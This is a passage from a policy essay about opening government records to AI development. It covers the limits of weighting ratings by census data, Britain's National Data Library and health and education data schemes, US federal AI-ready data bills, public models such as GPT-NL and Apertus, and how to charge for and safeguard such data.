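Census data make an evaluation representative in the features that a census records, such as age, sex and region, but not in people's values unless those features largely determine them, and the European results suggest that they don't. Suchecki and Florès used profiles that included country and answers about personal values, which no census collects, yet the profiles explained only a fifth of the variation in people's attitudes. Similarly, in the Dutch contest to predict births, people's stated intentions were more useful than their records. *PLURAL* (2026) offers some evidence from training. For India, examples based on real answers to values surveys aligned a small model better than the same number built from general-purpose personas.

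As with opt-outs, weighting can't correct for differences within a group between people who take part and people who refuse. Suppose older people who distrust computers decline to rate chatbots, and only 40 per cent of older people would approve of the answers, instead of the 50 per cent found among the 200 who took part. The true national figure is then 64 per cent. Weighting by age lowers the score from 74 to 68, which removes most of the error but leaves 4 points. Weighting can also increase the error. If the 200 were unusually critical and 90 per cent of older people would approve, the true figure would be 84, and weighting would move the score further from it. The evaluator has the same 1,000 ratings in both cases and can't tell from the census which one is real.

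Even a perfect estimate of public opinion doesn't settle what a model should do. If most people believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that agreed with them would be representative but wrong. Santurkar and colleagues describe their test as a probe and warn developers against just maximising the score, since matching a group's views could mean matching racist ones. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can work against their own interests, as when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm users.

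Political theorists have a similar dispute about members of parliament, which *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies to AI. A delegate does what constituents would do, while a trustee uses judgement on their behalf, as Edmund Burke promised the voters of Bristol in 1774. A delegate needs a representative sample. A trustee also needs one, to know whom a decision will affect and who objects, but can have good reasons to overrule the majority.

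It still matters who does the rating, because the PRISM panels showed that the choice of raters changes which model ranks first and who is worse off as a result. Matching raters to the census is a sensible minimum, and evaluators should publish each group's results and effective sample size next to the national score.

### What linked surveys could add

A survey organisation that can link its sample to registers learns something about the people who refused to take part. Suppose it draws a sample from the population register and invites those people to judge a model's health advice. Of those who accept, 200 are aged 50 or over, and half of them approve of the advice. The hospital register shows that half of residents in that age group have been in hospital in the past two years, but only 40 of the 200 raters have. Those 40 approve 30 per cent of the time, and the other 160 approve 55 per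 cent of the time.

Weighting the two groups equally lowers approval among older people from 50 to 42.5 per cent, and the national score from 68 to 65. The correction matters for this test because the people with the most experience of illness liked the advice least. It also makes the estimates less precise, since each of the 40 now needs a weight of 5 and the effective sample falls from 800 to about 590. The organisation would do better to use the register beforehand to invite more people who have been in hospital.

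Linked records could also show whether the advice raters approve of helps the people who follow it. For example, raters may like confident advice about claiming housing benefit, and the benefit office's records could later show whether people who followed it received the amount they were entitled to. An evaluator would need to assign the advice at random to know whether it affected what they received.

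The obstacles are legal as well as statistical. Raters would have to agree to have their answers linked to government registers, or a law would have to permit it, and the scores would have to pass an output check like any other result. People who distrust the state may be the most likely to refuse both the survey and the link. Registers can show that those who refused were poorer or more often ill, but not that they refused out of distrust, so the error that comes from differences in values would remain. Asking a small random sample of refusers again, in person and for higher pay, would reveal more about their views than linking another register.

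## Public interest: who gains from the data and who decides

A law can allow the use of government records, and a secure environment can protect them, while the public still gets little in return. Ministers who want to open records to AI developers usually appeal to the public interest, but that phrase is too vague to test. It becomes testable if one asks three things about a particular programme:

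- Who benefits? The gains may go to patients, taxpayers or a company's shareholders, and what the finished product costs matters as much as how well it works.
- Who controls the model? Control belongs to whoever can change it, restrict its uses or switch it off.
- Who can refuse? A person may be able to keep her record out, or an agency may be able to keep its files back.

People can benefit from government-held data without having a say in how it is used. If a company used a patient's hospital records to build a free triage tool, the patient might benefit from the tool but have no control over it and no chance to refuse the use of their records.

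### Britain's National Data Library

The Labour Party promised a National Data Library before it won the 2024 election, without explaining what it would be. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, gives the budget as over £100 million. The library opened in June 2026 as a new version of data.gov.uk, which has listed open government data since 2010. It offers only non-personal, aggregated data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). Lanman and Panayotova (2026) explain in *The National Data Library* that the site holds none of this data itself but links to files on other public bodies' websites, and that their team's main priority has been repair. They have removed 60,818 broken links, which cut the share of links that were broken from over 30 per cent to about 7 per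 cent.

The National Data Library's October roadmap (2026) lists data "beyond open data" among its long-term aims rather than its confirmed commitments. Under the roadmap, the library will not host data or force departments to publish it.

Horton (2026) reports in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built a prototype of the library with more than 100,000 public datasets and tested AI tools on it. When the tools couldn't reach or interpret the official figures, they used news articles and commercial databases instead. Several datasets labelled "crime" contained different local statistics that nobody could combine, and one Home Office dataset dated from 2018. A person who asks a chatbot about crime in her town may therefore get a worse answer than the government's own records would support. In January the government published guidelines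 on making datasets ready for AI, but the library has no power to enforce them.

The library's name also covers pilot projects, some of which need personal data. One would link data on households' earnings, benefits and energy use to find people who need help with their bills, which means making decisions about particular households. Another would link health, education and childcare records for young children in three areas of England. O'Malley points out in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that the children's project has little connection with the website beyond its theme. The pilot closest to AI development involves legal data from the National Archives, which could support cheap legal guidance for small businesses. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports that the exploratory stage of that work is complete.

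Ministers control the National Data Library, but departments can refuse to publish their data, which O'Malley considers the scheme's biggest weakness. Ian Murray, as digital minister, told O'Malley that persuading departments to share would be "more carrot than stick". The library's panel of outside experts could only advise, and it closed in September 2026, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). The culture department is now responsible for the library but not for AI policy, a split that is likely to make good decisions harder, according to Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026).

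### The Health Data Research Service

The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) is the British programme that deals with confidential records at scale. According to Becaris Publishing, the government has promised it £500 million, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, has promised £100 million. It is supposed to become a single secure point of access to regional and national health datasets and to be fully working by December 2030.

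HDRS is still building that service, but it has started funding research. Its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announces £7.2 million for eleven projects. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records to find out who is most at risk and what affects survival. Another will combine tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic information. Researchers still need approval and must work in secure environments.

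Patients stand to gain from better treatment, and so do the companies that sell it. A recruitment notice from HDRS described the service as directly accountable to ministers. Voters can therefore hold ministers responsible for it, but a new minister could also change the terms of access without asking Parliament, as long as existing law allowed it. Patients can refuse to share their data through opt-outs, but these have exceptions and caused much of the trouble over Foresight.

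### The education content store and the sale of access

In September 2024, England's Department for Education launched its content store, a collection of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and pupils' anonymised work that companies can use to build tools for marking homework and planning lessons. The department said that a language model's accuracy on a set of school tasks rose from 67 to 92 per cent when it had suitable material of this kind. The gain came from a small, well-chosen collection and did not require a national register.

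Pupils have an unusual power to refuse the use of their work in AI training. The department's guidance to schools says that pupils normally own the copyright in their original work, so a school needs permission before it lets anyone train a model on that work. For a younger child, a parent has to give permission. Copyright therefore gives pupils more say over their essays than data protection law gives them over their anonymised medical records.

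Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the store a good example of what the National Data Library would become. Tech Monitor reported in 2025 that he hoped to make money from public data within a decade, though only once people trusted the system. He also promised that foreign companies would not take the data abroad. That promise is hard to keep unless rules about who may receive data also cover later changes of ownership. The department built the store with Faculty, a British AI company, and in January 2026 Accenture, a consultancy headquartered in Ireland, agreed to buy Faculty.

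Murray also spoke of the library's "monetisation value". When O'Malley asked what rule separates free data from data for sale, Murray replied that there wasn't one yet. Both ministers served under Keir Starmer, whose government has ended, so their successors can choose differently. GOV.UK now lists announcements from that period, such as DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026), under a previous government.

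The Creative Content Exchange, a separate scheme described in techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data*, comes closer to an actual sale. The planned marketplace would license digitised collections from bodies such as the Imperial War Museums to AI developers. Photographs and manuscripts raise questions of copyright more than confidentiality, so testing prices with them is comparatively easy.

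### American plans for federal data

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) takes two approaches to federal data. It favours publishing more scientific datasets, and for restricted files it recommends controlled access:

- secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, where AI projects could use restricted federal data;
- an online portal for the National Secure Data Service, a trial descended from the linking service that the evidence commission proposed in 2017;
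- regulations that Congress required in 2018, under which statistical agencies could normally expect access to other agencies' files.

The plan recommends these measures but sets no deadlines. The Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit that supports them, called the regulations overdue. The plan does not change the secrecy laws, so a secure environment at the Department of Energy would not entitle anyone to bring in tax returns or census answers.

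Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* in the US Senate on 16 March 2026. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for making open federal data ready for AI. The White House would then require every agency to adopt them. The bill defines readiness by "the needs of artificial intelligence developers" and by public comments. Anyone could download the data, and the bill would not require them to pay or provide a public benefit in return.

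The bill goes further than its title suggests. It would also require NIST to identify federal data, beyond what is already open, that agencies should make available for AI development. It does not override the Privacy Act or tax secrecy, so NIST could list files protected by those laws, but listing them would not make them available. The bill also requires open datasets to protect individual privacy "to the greatest extent practicable", which is weak wording for files that anybody could copy.

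A similar House bill is less strict with agencies, because its guidelines would be voluntary, but stricter on privacy, because an amendment requires them to fit existing privacy statutes, according to the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, in a vote that Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates to late June. The Senate bill seems to have stalled. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026), a tracker page last copied in May, lists only its introduction, and the bill was not among the ten on the agenda in Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 25* (2026) that September. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

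### Two public language models

Some governments have funded their own models. In the Netherlands, the research institute TNO, the national forensic institute and SURF, which runs computing for universities, are building GPT-NL with €13.5 million of public money. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

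The government data in GPT-NL and Apertus is text that public bodies had already published, and a private developer could have used nearly all of it. GPT-NL's training data combines openly licensed Dutch documents, including official publications, with newspaper archives used under contract. Apertus was trained mostly on web pages, along with sources such as the translated proceedings of the European Parliament. Neither model was trained on tax, health or population registers.

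GPT-NL and Apertus are public-interest models because of how their makers decided who gains, who controls the model and who can refuse the use of their data. GPT-NL's makers plan to charge for commercial licences and pass part of the income to the publishers who supplied text, so they keep control of the model and share the gains. The Apertus team gave the weights away, which spreads the benefit widely but gives up control. The team also let website owners refuse. If an owner had since told crawlers to stay away, the team left out the site's pages even when an older crawl included them. People named in official documents on a website cannot opt out this way, because only whoever runs the site can.

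### The argument for reuse

Supporters of opening government records to AI usually reason like this:

1. Government records cover people whom web data miss.
2. The gains from using the records are public.
3. Safeguards can contain the risks.
4. Governments should therefore let researchers and developers use the records.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, has published one of the most ambitious British proposals. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, written for the institute with The Entrepreneurs Network, Johnson and Refsum (2025) propose that the National Data Library link departments' files without moving them. Trusted users would get a "Reader Pass", and anyone who abused it would go on a register of offenders. Johnson and Refsum estimate that spending £200 million on linking could return £1 billion at first, and that a full system could bring benefits of up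 to £13 billion a year.

The £1 billion figure is extrapolated from what ADR UK's existing research programme has achieved. The £13 billion figure comes from spreading an estimated £319 billion of benefits over the years to 2050. It covers better data access in general, so it isn't an estimate of what AI models would add. The same report also gives a high-end figure of £40 billion a year. These estimates give reason to expect benefits, but they are too far apart to be a good basis for a budget.

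### Whether records reach the people whom the web misses

Government records do include people who are missing from the web. An 85-year-old widow who has never posted online still has a pension, a doctor and perhaps a hospital stay on file. But her file contains codes and dates. A language model can't learn from it how she would phrase a question or what sort of answer she would find kind, which is what a model lacks when its training text comes mostly from younger people.

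But a developer can use her records without turning them into conversation, for example to help a model forecast disease among people of her age or to test whether its advice suits people in her circumstances. The premise therefore supports predictive models and evaluations much better than it supports training chatbots. For predictive models, the measured gains from covering a whole population have so far been modest, though larger gains are hoped for with rare diseases.

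### Commercial capture, fees and profit-sharing

Some critics say that companies will capture the gains from government data. Public Digital (2026), a consultancy, warns that when the state has no clear model for its own data, private firms step in to collect and sell it, and the state can lose control as well as revenue. Britain gave up control of one dataset in 2013, when it sold the Postcode Address File, the standard list of the country's addresses, along with Royal Mail. Public bodies and start-ups have depended on a private company's licence ever since.

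Data, unlike land, can serve any number of users at once. If a hospital gives one company access on terms it would offer to anyone, a competitor or a university can still use the same records. The risk of one firm capturing the benefits becomes serious when its contract is exclusive, or when only that firm can afford to use data available to everyone. The usual remedies are fees and a share of the profits.

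The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has long favoured low fees. Its 2008 recommendation on public sector information advised governments to charge no more than the marginal cost of maintaining and distributing data where possible, and to give clear policy grounds for any higher charge. The economic reason is that a higher price can exclude users who would pay more than it costs to supply them. If one more copy of a dataset costs £100 to supply and a university would pay £5,000 for it, a price of £20,000 excludes the university and saves only £100. A 2021 recommendation favours making data as open as possible, with restricted access where privacy or other interests require it.

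Scotland follows this principle for confidential data as well. RDS, which arranges access there, says in *Changes to prices for accessing Scottish datasets* that its fees recover the cost of the service and don't charge for the data. Johnson and Refsum instead propose tiered fees, with companies paying more than academics. This avoids shutting out universities, but someone has to decide how to classify cases such as a professor's start-up.

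English hospitals have mostly had to work out alone what to charge for their data. Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*, wrote costing advice for hospital trusts in the north of England because no published guidance existed. They separate the cost of a project, such as staff time and computing, from the value of the data, which also reflects clinical expertise and public trust, but they set no prices. They warn that without a common approach, trusts may undervalue their data or weaken one another's position, presumably because a company can go to whichever trust asks for the least.

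Suppose a trust spends £60,000 preparing records for a company that wants to build a triage model. After those costs, three possible deals leave the trust with:

| Deal | If the model fails | If it earns £20 million in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays the trust's costs | £0 | £0 |
| Company pays a fixed £200,000 | £140,000 | £140,000 |
| Company pays the costs plus 2 per cent of sales | £0 | £400,000 |

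The royalty on sales is worth more than the fixed fee only if the model has more than a 35 per cent chance of success, and most new medical products have a lower chance than that. If the buyers are NHS hospitals, the royalty also returns a small part of the health service's own money, and a discount would be simpler.

Taking shares in the company is riskier still. Several NHS trusts accepted shares in Sensyne Health in return for access to anonymised patient records. The share price collapsed, the company left the stock market in 2022, and the trusts ended up with very little. Any deal that pays by results also gives the public body a stake in the product, so it is no longer a neutral judge of whether the product should have the data.

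Besides charging money, a data holder could secure a public return by requiring the company to publish its test results, offer the health service a fair price, or let outside researchers examine the model. These conditions are easy to set at the start but hard to add later. They also address what people asked for in focus groups that Ipsos ran for the UK government in early 2025. Participants wanted to know who could get which data and why, and wanted benefits they would notice in their own lives.

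### Later reuse and the limits of safeguards

One objection to the third premise is that safeguards may not last. They depend on the people who run them, and a later government can have different aims. In the United States, for example, the IRS passed taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. A model could be repurposed in the same way. One that a health department trained to find people who miss appointments would also be good at finding people who avoid officials.

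Johnson and Refsum propose a new law that would make the library an independent public body, with a public register of approved projects. The law would constrain ministers, who would need Parliament's consent to repeal it. But the long-term plan also includes a consistent personal number across government systems. Such a number makes Danish registers very useful to researchers, and it would be just as useful to an official who wanted to trace one person through every department. Johnson and Refsum would add the number only under strict safeguards, so protection against such tracing would depend heavily on the law that creates those safeguards.

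medConfidential draws the line in a different place. The group accepts AI research on NHS records and wants researchers to train and test models inside the secure environment, using only the records of patients who have not objected. What should leave is the finding, for example that a drug helps a certain kind of patient, because other doctors can check and challenge a finding. The model itself should stay behind. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed in 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could act on that sentence without receiving anyone's data.

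This position is strong when the useful result fits in a sentence, but weaker when a prediction combines hundreds of weak signals, as a triage score may do. medConfidential suggests that researchers use principal component analysis, a standard method that reduces many variables to a few combinations, to help explain what their model has found. That can show which features tend to vary together, but it won't reproduce the model's predictions for a new patient. A hospital could run the model itself, under the health service's control, or the researchers could look for a simpler model that a checker can read. In the Dutch contest to predict births, boosted trees did at least as well as much larger models, which suggests that such a model is often available.

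### The cost of leaving the data idle

These objections all concern the harm of using records, but supporters reply that not using them also does harm. Suppose 200,000 people take a drug that seriously injures one in a thousand of them each year. If researchers could have spotted the pattern in linked records but had to wait a year for approval, the delay injures up to 200 people. Those people won't know that the delay harmed them, whereas a patient whose file leaks can complain to a regulator and a newspaper. Officials who approve access therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

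The argument that delaying access to government records harms the public is sound, but only for some projects. The project must have a question that can be answered from the records, a finding that somebody would act on, and no quicker or safer way to get that finding. A study of drug side effects can meet all three conditions, but a proposal to train a general model because it may turn out to be useful meets none of them, and any estimate of the harm from delaying it is a guess.

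Privacy law is not always what limits the use of government data. Global Government Forum interviewed 12 of the most senior British civil servants, and several said that perceived risk and the lack of a clear incentive usually hinder sharing more than legal limits do. The Open Data Institute's prototype ran into bad labels and outdated files in data that anyone was free to use.
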